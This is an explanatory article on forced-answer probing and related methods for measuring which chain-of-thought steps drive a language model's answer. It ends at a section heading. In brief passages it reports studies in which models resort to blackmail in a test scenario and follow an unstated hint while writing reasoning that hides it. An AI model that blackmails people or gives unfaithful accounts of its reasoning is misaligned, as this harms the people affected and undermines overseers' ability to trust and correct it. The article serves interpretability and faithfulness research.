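# What forced-answer probing of chain-of-thought traces measures

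## Reasoning traces and the questions asked about them

Forced-answer probing is a technique for studying how a language model reaches an answer. An experimenter cuts off the model's written reasoning at many points, making the model answer immediately each time, to find out when the answer becomes available. Researchers disagree about what a sudden rise in the accuracy of those answers means. Some think it measures the causal contribution of the step just before it, while others think it shows only when enough information had built up.

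### How a model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model cannot erase anything, so everything it writes on the way to an answer becomes input for the tokens that follow. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to study such text sentence by sentence, since older methods of analysis mostly look at a single pass through the network.

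The text before the final answer is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In 2023 experimenters usually had to prompt for it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, opened the model's reply with "Let's think step by step" and got traces of four sentences on average. Reasoning models write traces without any such prompt and at far greater length, because developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its final answer is right. The one that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens, on ten hard mathematics problems. (The 2023 questions were easier, so the comparison is a loose one.)

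The program that picks each token usually draws at random, in proportion to the tokens' probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the draw. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%, and a temperature near zero leaves only the likelier token. Many experiments also exclude the least likely tokens. A "top-p" of 0.95 keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Bogdan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

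Since every token feeds into all the later ones, one different draw early on can lead to another method and another answer. Behind a single question there is a whole distribution of traces, and so a distribution of answers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set this out as a formula, which in simplified form reads:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | trace, question) × P(trace | question)

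The sum runs over all possible traces, and the probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the question and the steps before it. Answers can vary widely from trace to trace. Bogdan and colleagues chose their ten problems from a thousand because the model solved each of them between 25% and 75% of the time.

No one can list all the possible traces, so experimenters sample them. They fix a prefix (the question plus the trace up to some step), let the model continue as usual until it answers, and repeat this perhaps 100 times. Each completion is called a rollout, or free continuation. The share of rollouts that end in a given answer estimates the prefix's continuation value for that answer. The estimate is noisy. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 rollouts and about 11 with 20, so small changes from one sentence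 to the next may be due to chance. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled hundreds of continuations per position from two small models and found that most of these small changes disappeared. The distribution of answers stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches and changed sharply at a few forking points. The term comes from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), where a forking token is one whose replacement by another token leads to a very different outcome. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) conclude from this randomness that a single trace is not enough to support a causal claim about the model.

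### Why it matters which steps count

One motive for studying reasoning traces is oversight. Long traces seem to offer a chance to catch bad intentions or flawed logic by reading, a hope that Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) express in *Reasoning Theater*, but a reader can easily focus on the wrong sentence. Macar and colleagues studied a test scenario in which models resort to blackmail. Sentences about the model's own survival, which look like the motive, had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that laid out a plan had more. A second motive is debugging, because the sentence that led a solution astray may come long before the first wrong number. A third is saving tokens. Boppana and colleagues stopped models once a small classifier, reading the model's internal activity, was confident of the answer. This saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and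 30% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with similar accuracy. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) shortened traces by up to 55% in a similar way in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. Saving tokens only requires knowing when the answer is ready, but oversight and debugging require knowing what produced it, which is harder to find out.

Much of this work is framed as research on faithfulness. Under the definition that Lanham and colleagues adopt, a trace is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Reasoning is post-hoc if the model writes it after the answer is already settled. The trace always comes before the answer on the page, so this order doesn't show when the answer was settled. Some authors use "post-hoc" more narrowly. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) applies it only to cases where the answer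 is fixed before the trace begins, a "pre-committed answer".

Post-hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning overlap, but they are not the same. Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc. For example, a student who already knows a result may still write an honest proof of it. Unfaithful reasoning can also influence a model's answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and selected traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. When they put opening portions of those traces into a prompt with no hint, the model chose the hinted answer more often, and the effect grew as they included more of the trace.

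### Three questions about one sum

Yu and colleagues illustrate their method with the problem of computing 99² + 99 + 1 mentally. Suppose a model writes the following trace and then answers 9,901.

1. The first two terms share a factor of 99, so together they make 99 × 100.
2. That is 9,900.
3. Adding 1 gives 9,901.
4. Check: 99² is 9,801, and 9,801 + 99 + 1 is 9,901.

*When could the model give the answer?* It might be able to before line 1 if it can do the whole sum unaided, after line 1 if it can do the remaining arithmetic without writing it down, or not before line 3. This is a question about availability, which an experimenter can investigate by cutting the trace after each line and demanding an answer.

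*Which step changed the answer the model was likely to reach?* Suppose that without line 1 the model usually tries to square 99 and makes a mistake half the time, so 50% of free continuations from the bare question end in the correct answer, 9,901. With line 1, suppose 90% do. (Both numbers are invented.) Line 1 then did the most to raise the chance of a correct answer, even if a forced answer is correct only after line 2 or 3, because a model that has written line 1 will almost certainly write those lines too. To measure this effect, the experimenter has to let the model continue freely both with and without the step.

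*Which earlier text does the model use when it answers?* It may copy "9,901" from line 3 or line 4. Changing line 1 of the finished trace would then leave the answer the same, even though line 1 shaped the lines that followed. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a similar difference between writing a trace and reading one. The model was right 27% of the time when stopped after the third step of its own reasoning and 56% of the time with the complete trace, so it needed the later steps while it was writing. When given a finished chain to read, it mostly copied the stated answer instead of working through the reasoning again.

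Bogdan and colleagues tried a method for each question on the same set of traces. They forced an answer at every sentence and compared rollouts with and without each sentence. They also blocked attention from later text to a chosen sentence; attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Different kinds of sentence scored highest under forced answers and under rollouts.

### Interventions and effects

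Each of these methods is an intervention, in which the experimenter sets something from outside and sees what changes. Similarly, in a drug trial, the experimenter decides who gets the drug rather than leaving it to the patients' own habits. An intervention doesn't have to be carried out by a person, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as any suitably independent causal process.

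The methods differ in what they control. Rollouts fix one step and let the model generate the rest of the trace. Blocking attention limits which earlier text the model can use. Forced answering sets the point at which reasoning ends, and *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes it as explicitly intervening to halt further reasoning. Forced answers therefore give causal information about what the model does when it is stopped at that point. Researchers disagree about whether they also measure the causal weight of a single step. Scalena and colleagues treat the change in the model's confidence from one cut to the next as the contribution of the sentence in between. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) treats large jumps in answer probability as evidence about timing, not about a step's importance.

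The theory of causation distinguishes total effects from direct effects. The total effect of one thing on another is how the second changes when one sets the first and lets everything in between respond. The direct effect is how the second changes when one holds everything in between fixed. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis. The pill's total effect combines the harm and the benefit, while its direct effect is the harm alone. In the sum, line 1 has a large total effect on the answer and perhaps no direct effect, because it affects the answer only through the lines after it. Bogdan and colleagues describe their own methods in these terms, saying that comparing rollouts gives a total effect and that blocking attention is an attempt to isolate direct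 effects.

The other distinction is between necessity and sufficiency. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines both as probabilities. For someone who was exposed to a hazard and fell ill, the probability of necessity is the chance that they would have stayed well without the exposure. For someone healthy and unexposed, the probability of sufficiency is the chance that exposure would have made them ill. Line 3 of the sum is close to sufficient, since a model given only "Adding 1 gives 9,901" will very likely answer 9,901. It is hardly necessary, because a model that has reached 9,900 can add 1 without writing it down. Cutting a trace short and forcing an answer also tests sufficiency, but of the whole prefix rather than its last line.

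Yu and colleagues apply both ideas to traces. They first check that the whole chain yields the right answer. Then they replace each step in turn, have a model write a new continuation, and drop the step if the new chains still yield the right answer. In one setting, on grade-school word problems, this cut the average trace from 114 tokens to 27, and accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. Much of the original text was unnecessary in this sense, though the test cannot rule out that the model used those steps when it first wrote them.

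### Measuring how far the answers shift

Many researchers compare the distributions of answers with and without a reasoning step using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a single number for how much two distributions differ. It is the average extra surprise of someone who expects outcomes to follow one distribution, Q, when they actually follow another, P. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that are common under P.

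With the invented figures for the sum, P is the distribution without line 1 (50% right, 50% wrong) and Q the distribution with it (90% right, 10% wrong). Using natural logarithms:

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

Swapping P and Q changes the result to about 0.37. A high score means only that a step changed the answers, not that it helped. If line 1 had lowered the success rate from 50% to 10%, the divergence would also have been 0.51. Macar and colleagues studied a model that decided, yes or no, whether to invite job candidates to an interview. They used the difference in the rate of yes answers before and after a sentence, which shows whether the sentence raised or lowered that rate.

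## How a forced answer is obtained and scored

To force answers, an experimenter needs a finished trace, a set of places to cut it, and a short text that makes the model answer.

1. Give the model a question, let it reason and answer as usual, and save the trace.
2. Divide the trace into n steps.
3. Keep the question and the first i steps, and delete everything after them.
4. Close the reasoning block. Reasoning models write their traces between two markers, and inserting the closing marker early moves the model on to the part of its reply where the answer belongs.
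5. Append a suffix, the opening words of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is \boxed{". (In the typesetting language LaTeX, this command draws a box around a result.)
6. Let the model write a few tokens, and record the answer.
7. Go back to 3 and repeat for every i from 0 to n.

At i = 0 the model answers from the question alone, and at i = n it has the whole trace. The result is a probability for each possible answer at each cut. Let F(i) be the probability that the model gives a particular answer, a, when forced after step i:

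F(i) = P(a | question, steps 1 to i, end of reasoning, suffix)

For the earlier sum, 99² + 99 + 1, F(i) for the correct answer, 9,901, might be 10% with no reasoning, 30% after line 1, 95% after line 2, and 99% after line 3 and after line 4. (These numbers are also invented.) Plotting them against i gives a forced-answer curve with a jump at line 2. The formula includes the suffix because changing its wording can change the values. Wang and Zhu (2026) found this when they compared five wordings in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*.

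### Making the model answer at once

A model that is only asked for its answer may start reasoning again, so asking differs from forcing. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) distinguishes the two. In its "requested" condition, the prompt asks for the answer alone. In its "forced" condition, the experimenters write the opening of the answer box themselves and allow at most 16 more tokens. Boppana and colleagues allowed only one token. They closed the reasoning block and opened a small data record whose only field was the answer, using the wording that most often produced an option letter immediately.

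Other experimenters stop the model by starting a new exchange. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) did this with five of the seven models in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*. They sent the partial trace back in a new request, with reasoning switched off and an instruction not to show any work. With the other two models, they closed the reasoning block and supplied the word "Answer:". They compared the forced answers with those of Jev, a separate model that picks an option without writing any text. On questions where the reasoning was cut off at 1,500 tokens, forced answers were less accurate than Jev's by 6.9 percentage points for the five models given a new request and by 12.8 points for the other two. Each model in this comparison went through only one procedure, so the difference between the groups may come from the models rather than the procedures.

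### One answer, many answers or probabilities

The way to read the answer that takes the least compute is greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token each time. Wang and Zhu used it, stopping at the bracket that closes the box or after 64 tokens. Greedy decoding gives one answer per cut, so it can't distinguish a 51% probability of 9,901 from a 100% probability. It can also make a small change look large. If F(i) rises from 45% to 55% and there is only one rival answer, the greedy answer flips from wrong to right in a single step. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports about three brief flips per trace, in which the most likely answer changed and then changed back within three steps. The paper filters these out by accepting a new answer only after it has held for several steps in a row.

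Sampling several forced answers at the same point shows how much they vary. Bogdan and colleagues drew 100 at every sentence, or more than 14,000 for a trace of average length. Each answer is only a few tokens long, so this takes far less compute than the same number of rollouts.

For multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities for the option letters are available without any sampling. Boppana and colleagues rescaled the probabilities for A, B, C and D to add up to 100%. Rescaling hides how likely the model was to answer at all. If the model gives A a probability of 2% and the other three letters 1% each, with the remaining 95% on words that would continue the reasoning, the rescaled figure for A is 40%. A prompt that reliably produces a letter, like the one Boppana and colleagues chose, reduces this problem.

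Open-ended answers are difficult to score for a different reason, because the same answer can be written in different tokens, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Scalena and colleagues used a program to judge whether two answers were equivalent. But they measured the model's confidence by the probability of a single token, so they had to discard traces in which two different answers began with the same token.

### What counts as a match

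Some studies score forced answers against the correct answer, and others against the model's own answer after its full trace. The two scores can differ completely. If a model wrongly gives the sum as 9,801 every time it is forced to answer and again at the end of its trace, its forced answers agree with its final answer 100% of the time and are correct 0% of the time. Scalena and colleagues scored against the model's own answer because they wanted to know when the model settled on an answer, right or wrong. Wang and Zhu scored against the correct answer.

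A model that gives the correct answer when forced at one cut may give a wrong one at a later cut. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore scores each prefix on two measures. Availability is whether the model can give the correct answer at that prefix, and what the paper calls observed commitment is whether it continues to give that answer at every later cut. An experimenter can check commitment only after the trace is complete.

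### Where to cut

Bogdan and colleagues cut after each sentence, as did Scalena and colleagues, while Boppana and colleagues cut after each paragraph. Wang and Zhu cut at every tenth of the trace's length in tokens, wherever that fell. On a trace of 144 sentences, cuts at every tenth leave about 14 sentences between measurements, so a jump can only be traced to a span of about that length. Bogdan and colleagues preferred sentences to paragraphs because a paragraph is more likely to combine several reasoning steps. Finer cuts take more compute, and if each point is a sample, they also produce more small fluctuations that are only noise.

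### Guessing and excluded traces

A forced-answer curve rarely starts at zero. With four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time, and the curve rises from there. Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers to GPQA-Diamond questions began near this level. They left the benchmark out of their comparison of smaller models because the questions were so hard that those models' choices collapsed onto particular options. Lucky guesses are much less likely on free-response questions. On grade-school word problems, *The Last Word Often Wins* reports that fewer than 4% of correct answers were available after the first step.

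The choice of traces also shapes the curve. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace whose question the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This suits a study of how answers form, but it means that every remaining curve has to rise substantially, whether suddenly or gradually. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often reasoning makes no difference.

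Scoring also needs a rule for replies that contain no answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* excludes a reply if the model resumes its calculation, whereas Wang and colleagues count an unreadable answer as wrong. It seems plausible that models resume calculating more often when the trace is cut early. If so, excluding those replies gives higher accuracy at the start of the curve than counting them as wrong would.

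### Forced-answer importance

To get a score for each step, Bogdan and colleagues compare the forced answers just before it with those just after it. The forced-answer importance of step i is the KL divergence between the two distributions:

importance(i) = Σ Fₐ(i − 1) × ln[Fₐ(i − 1) / Fₐ(i)]

Here Fₐ(i) is F(i) for answer a, and the sum runs over all answers. In the invented example, with all wrong answers counted as a single answer, line 1 scores 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.3) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.7) ≈ −0.11 + 0.23 = 0.12. Line 2 scores 1.50, line 3 scores 0.04 and line 4 scores zero.

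When the score is estimated from samples, the formula divides by zero if an answer appears in the samples taken before a step but in none of the 100 taken after it, so the experimenter has to give unseen answers some small probability. Scalena and colleagues instead use the change in the model's confidence from one cut to the next, which does not have this problem.

### The early-answering experiment of 2023

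The test predates reasoning models. Lanham and colleagues called it early answering and ran it on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight multiple-choice tasks. They sampled 100 traces per question and cut each one before the first sentence and after every sentence. The model had no reasoning block to close, so they added a user message asking for the single most likely answer and wrote the start of the model's reply. They compared the model's top option at each cut with its answer after the full trace.

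Lanham and colleagues summarized each task by the area over the curve, which is the area between the agreement curve and a horizontal line at 100%. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, describe computing such an area with trapezoids. Suppose that agreement for four-sentence traces is 40%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% at the five cuts. The gaps below the line are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Averaging neighboring gaps gives 0.55, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 1.4. Each strip is a quarter of the trace wide, so the area is 1.4 / 4 = 0.35. Lanham and colleagues computed an area for each trace length and averaged these, weighting each length by its share of the traces.

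The larger the area, the more of its trace the model needed before it would give its final answer.

| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% | 1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% | −4.7 |
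| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% | 0.8 |

Guessing limits how high these scores can go. AQuA questions have five options, so a model that guessed at random until the last sentence of a four-sentence chain of thought would score about 0.70, not 1.

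Lanham and colleagues were surprised by how weakly the area was related to the accuracy gained from reasoning. LogiQA has the second-largest area but almost no gain. The correlation across all eight tasks is about 0.7, but it falls to about −0.1 without AQuA. A trace can change many answers without improving accuracy if it makes as many correct answers wrong as it makes wrong answers correct. The area is much more closely related to accuracy *without* reasoning. The better the model did without reasoning, the less its trace changed its answers.

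They argued that if further steps no longer change the answer, the model probably wrote those steps post hoc, after the conclusion was inevitable. By this standard, post-hoc reasoning was common on the two ARC tasks and much rarer on AQuA. A second test, in which they added mistakes to the traces, produced almost the same ranking of tasks. They did not claim to have found which sentence was responsible for an answer, and the area can't be used to identify it, because a curve that climbs steadily from 0 to 100% and one that jumps from 0 to 100% at the midpoint both have an area of about 0.5.

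Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the same test to compare three ways of reasoning. Their model either wrote an ordinary trace, split the question into smaller ones and answered them in a single text, or answered each smaller question separately without seeing the original question. The areas were 10.8, 11.7 and 20.5 respectively, on a scale of 0 to 100. They concluded that the model relied more on its reasoning when it answered the smaller questions separately, although its accuracy was then 82%, against 86% with ordinary traces. Two of their four tasks offered only two options, so guessing would produce 50% agreement on half the questions.

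### Later use as a measure of faithfulness

Later authors have changed the score while keeping its name. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) computes the area from accuracy, measured at every fifth of the trace, instead of from agreement with the model's own answer. With this change, a model that is wrong from beginning to end gets the same high score as one that needs all of its reasoning, unless the experimenter removes questions that the model never gets right.

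To compare models of different sizes with less computation, Lanham and colleagues used only the first point of the curve, which shows how often the answer is the same with no trace as with a full one. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) tested this version on three families of open models in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. Weak models often gave the same answer both times because they favored a certain letter. To correct for this, the researchers divided the agreement rate by how often a model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected score rose and fell with accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit), which made them doubt that it measured faithfulness.

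*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares early answering with human judgments of whether individual traces are faithful. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Across four models and two datasets, kappa was below zero for five of the eight model-dataset pairs, and the highest value was 0.39. Human judges cannot observe a model's internal reasoning, so the low scores may partly reflect errors in their judgments.

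## Why a jump in forced-answer accuracy does not identify the step that produced it

The step with the highest forced-answer importance may not be the one that produced the answer, as Bogdan and colleagues explain. A sentence that is essential to an answer may come late in every trace the model writes. Forced answers are mostly wrong until it appears, so earlier sentences score low, including the one that led the model to write it. Plotting a second curve beside the forced-answer curve makes this argument exact.

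### A second curve

Let V(i) be the continuation value of answer a after step i:

V(i) = P(final answer is a | question, steps 1 to i, free continuation)

F(i) and V(i) depend on the same text and differ only in what the model does next. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls V the "potential" of a partial trace and estimates it from 128 rollouts. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) borrows its terms from reinforcement learning and defines the importance of a step as its advantage, V(i) − V(i − 1), where the answer a can be either the correct one or the one the model originally gave.

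In reinforcement learning terms, F is the value of a policy of answering immediately. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a value of this kind in training to reward a model for progress, meaning an increase in how well a "prover" can answer from the text so far. The prover can be the same model after its reasoning block has ended.

The curves F(n) and V(n) nearly meet at the end of the trace. The model has no reasoning left to do, so both are the probability of answer a, given the whole trace. They can still differ slightly because the experimenter's suffix replaces the words the model would have used to begin its reply.

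Before a trace states its answer, forced-answer accuracy and accuracy after further reasoning can differ widely. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut one model's traces into ten segments and gave progressively longer prefixes to weaker models, which either had to answer at once or could continue reasoning. They counted only runs in which the original trace was correct and the weaker model was right at least once. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, 94.5% of the first correct forced answers came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. When the weaker models could continue reasoning, 88% of their first correct answers came before that point. The prefix does not account for all of this early success, since the weaker models could solve between 16% and 46% of the problems unaided.

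### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model solves a problem in six steps. In step 2 it chooses a method, with a 0.5 probability of choosing the right one, and in steps 3 to 6 it carries out the calculation. The right method always succeeds, while the wrong one succeeds 10% of the time. In the trace below, the model chose the right method.

| Step | What the step does | F | Change in F | V | Change in V |
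|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Question only | 0.05 | | 0.55 | |
| 1 | Restates the problem | 0.05 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 2 | Picks the right method | 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Computes | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | Computes | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | Computes | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 6 | Computes and states the result | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |

V begins at 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55. It rises by 0.45 at step 2 and then stays at 1.00, because the model always reaches the correct answer once it has picked the right method. F doesn't change at step 2, because the model has named a method but doesn't yet have a number to report. F jumps by 0.80 at step 6, which has no effect on V. An engineer who wanted to know why this model fails on some attempts would therefore find the reason at step 2, not step 6.

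The changes also add up to different totals, 0.95 for F and 0.45 for V. F starts from the model's accuracy without reasoning, so its total is the gain from reasoning over answering immediately. V starts from the model's average accuracy when it reasons, so its total is how much better this trace did than the average one. Step 6 can therefore account for most of the rise in F by doing work that every successful trace does.

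### Why a predetermined step leaves V unchanged

Every rollout from a prefix begins with some next step and then carries on as a rollout from the longer prefix. V before the step is therefore an average of the values after it:

V(i − 1) = Σ P(s | question, steps 1 to i − 1) × Vₛ(i)

The sum runs over all possible next steps s, and Vₛ(i) is the continuation value if the model writes s. The expected change in V is therefore zero, which makes V a martingale. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same proof for single tokens. In the example, the model is equally likely to pick the right method at step 2, which raises V by 0.45, or the wrong one, which lowers V by 0.45.

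Now suppose the model writes a certain step with probability p, counting all rewordings as the same step. A share p of the rollouts from the shorter prefix already contain it. If V_alt(i) is the average value after the alternatives, then:

V(i) − V(i − 1) = (1 − p) × [V(i) − V_alt(i)]

The bracket is at most 1, so the advantage is at most 1 − p. A step that the model writes 99% of the time can raise V by at most one percentage point, whatever it contains.

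*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) addresses the same effect for single tokens. It samples 256 continuations from just before a token and 256 from just after. The first set already includes the token at its usual rate, so the paper corrects for this to get the gain over an alternative token. In the example, the gain from the right method over the wrong one is 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90, twice the advantage. The model always writes step 6, so there is no alternative to compare it with.

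A flat stretch of V doesn't show that the steps in it are useless. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression and reaches the right result from any point in its trace. A step that evaluates part of the expression has zero advantage, even though it is logically necessary and a different step might have led to a wrong answer. Bachmann and colleagues make the same point about a long multiplication that a model can do reliably but can't skip.

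V can change only while the outcome is uncertain. *TRACE* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the squares of all later changes in V add up, on average, to V(1 − V). The paper uses this result to decide where extra rollouts will teach a model most during training. At the start of the constructed example, the formula gives 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Step 2 contributes 0.45² = 0.2025. The remaining 0.045 comes from the half of the traces that picked the wrong method, where V is now 0.10 and the squares of later changes add up to 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 on average. On easy questions V starts near 1 and usually changes little. On MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark on which models already do well, Wang and Zhu found that continuing from the first tenth of a trace beat starting afresh by only 1.4 percentage points for one model.

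Unlike V, F can rise predictably, because F(i) doesn't have to equal the average of what F will be one step later. Once the model has picked the right method, anyone who knows how it calculates can predict that F will climb from 0.05 to 1.00.

The martingale property of V follows from averaging over the model's own continuations, so it holds even for a model that reasons badly. Other measures of a model's current opinion may lack it. A rational Bayesian reasoner's beliefs are a martingale because no one should be able to predict which way new evidence will move them. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to rate the beliefs that language models expressed before and after reasoning about forecasting questions, contested opinions and paper reviews. The changes were often predictable because models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned.

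### Choosing traces by their outcome

The average change in V is zero only over all the traces a model would write, but researchers often choose traces by how they ended. Bogdan and colleagues, for example, used one correct and one incorrect trace per problem. Bachmann and colleagues prove that among correct traces, the average V never falls from one token to the next.

In the constructed example, 91% (0.5 / 0.55) of the traces that end correctly picked the right method. Their average V rises from 0.55 to 0.91 × 1.00 + 0.09 × 0.10 ≈ 0.92 after step 2. All the traces that end incorrectly picked the wrong method, and their V falls to 0.10. Weighting the two groups by their shares of all traces, 55% and 45%, brings the average back to 0.55.

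Selection changes which traces go into the average, but it doesn't change V at any prefix, so step 6 still has an advantage of zero. V can also fall in individual traces even if the average never does. Bachmann and colleagues tested six models on AIME problems and found that only 15% to 45% of correct traces had a steadily rising V. Their theorem is only about the average, so the erratic curves in the other traces don't contradict it, although they describe them as going against it.

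### Facts that work only together

A jump can mislead even when every step was equally open to chance. Suppose a question asks for a three-digit code, and the model has to recall three facts, each of which fixes one digit. When forced to answer, it guesses any missing digits at random. Forced-answer accuracy, F, is then 0.001 with no facts, 0.01 with one, 0.1 with two and 1 with all three. The last fact raises F by 0.90, and the first by only 0.009. If the model had recalled a different fact last, that fact would have raised F by 0.90 instead.

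Each fact is equally informative, since each divides the number of possible codes by ten. On a logarithmic scale, F would rise by the same amount each time. No change of scale would spread the rise across the facts if the question instead asked for the last digit of the *sum* of the three digits. Knowing any two digits would leave all ten answers equally likely, so F would stay at 0.1 until the third fact raised it to 1.

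The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages each fact's contribution over all possible orders. Each of the three facts comes last in two of the six orders, and by symmetry each receives a third of the total rise. Gao (2023), in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, applied the method to language models because changing one number at a time can miss that an output depends on several. If a model takes a vote among three earlier values, changing one of them hardly affects the output, but Shapley values give each a third of the credit. Gao blanked out different combinations of numbers in a trace and measured how this changed the probability of later numbers. In one sample trace, the credit was more spread out for more capable models.

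The number of combinations grows exponentially, so Gao included only the numbers in the trace. A commenter on the post raised the more basic objection that Shapley values assume the pieces can be added in any order, while order matters to a language model. Gao's method does keep the text in order, because it blanks numbers in place. But many of the combinations keep a result while blanking the numbers used to compute it, and a model would be unlikely to write such a trace. The equal shares are therefore better evidence of how a model reads a finished trace than of how it wrote one.

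Later work has extended the approach or looked for methods that need less computation. *SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) computes Shapley values for the mathematical expressions in a prompt's worked examples. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) fits a causal model to the parts of a trace, and the number of runs this takes grows only in proportion to the number of parts.

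### More than one route to the answer

In the earlier sum, line 4 checks the result of line 3 by another method and adds nothing to F. If the model had done the check first, the check would have raised F and line 3's calculation would have looked redundant. A test that deletes one line at a time instead makes both lines look unnecessary, because the model can answer from either one.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, designed a score that can detect such backups. They slightly change the numbers in a step and force an answer right after it, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier numbers changed too. The score is the average size of the two effects. Changing a redundant check makes little difference when the earlier steps are intact, but when they contain errors, a correct check may restore the right answer. Most steps scored very low. For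 one small model on AIME problems, the mean was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

This score still depends on the order of the steps, because the forced answer comes immediately after the step under test. In the three-digit code example, if the model uses every digit as written, the three facts would score about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5. Zhao and colleagues report that later steps tend to score higher, which may be partly due to their position.

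### Restated results and silent calculation

People often say that F rises as information accumulates, which requires a particular meaning of "information." A mathematical question already determines its answer, so no step of the solution adds information about the answer in the standard sense defined by Claude Shannon. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead defines information relative to what an observer can compute, so calculation alone can increase it. F reflects the information usable by a model that has only a few tokens in which to answer.

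A jump in forced-answer accuracy can fall on a step that states what earlier steps already implied. Suppose a trace has established that x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, and the next line is "x = 7". If the model can't solve the equations without writing, accuracy jumps at that line, although the difficult part may have been setting up the equations. On a multiple-choice question, accuracy can also jump at a line that only matches a finished result to option C.

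A model can also calculate silently during the forced answer, since it does some computation for every token of the suffix and the answer. In the sum, F reached 95% after line 2 because the model could add the 1 without writing it down. On MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge-heavy multiple-choice questions, Cheng and colleagues found that 64.4% of first correct forced answers came before the trace stated the answer. Models given the same MMLU-Pro trace also differed in accuracy from the start, and the gaps persisted through much of the trace, while on AIME their accuracy curves almost coincided. The same trace can therefore produce a jump at different steps in different models.

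### The case for forced answers as causal evidence

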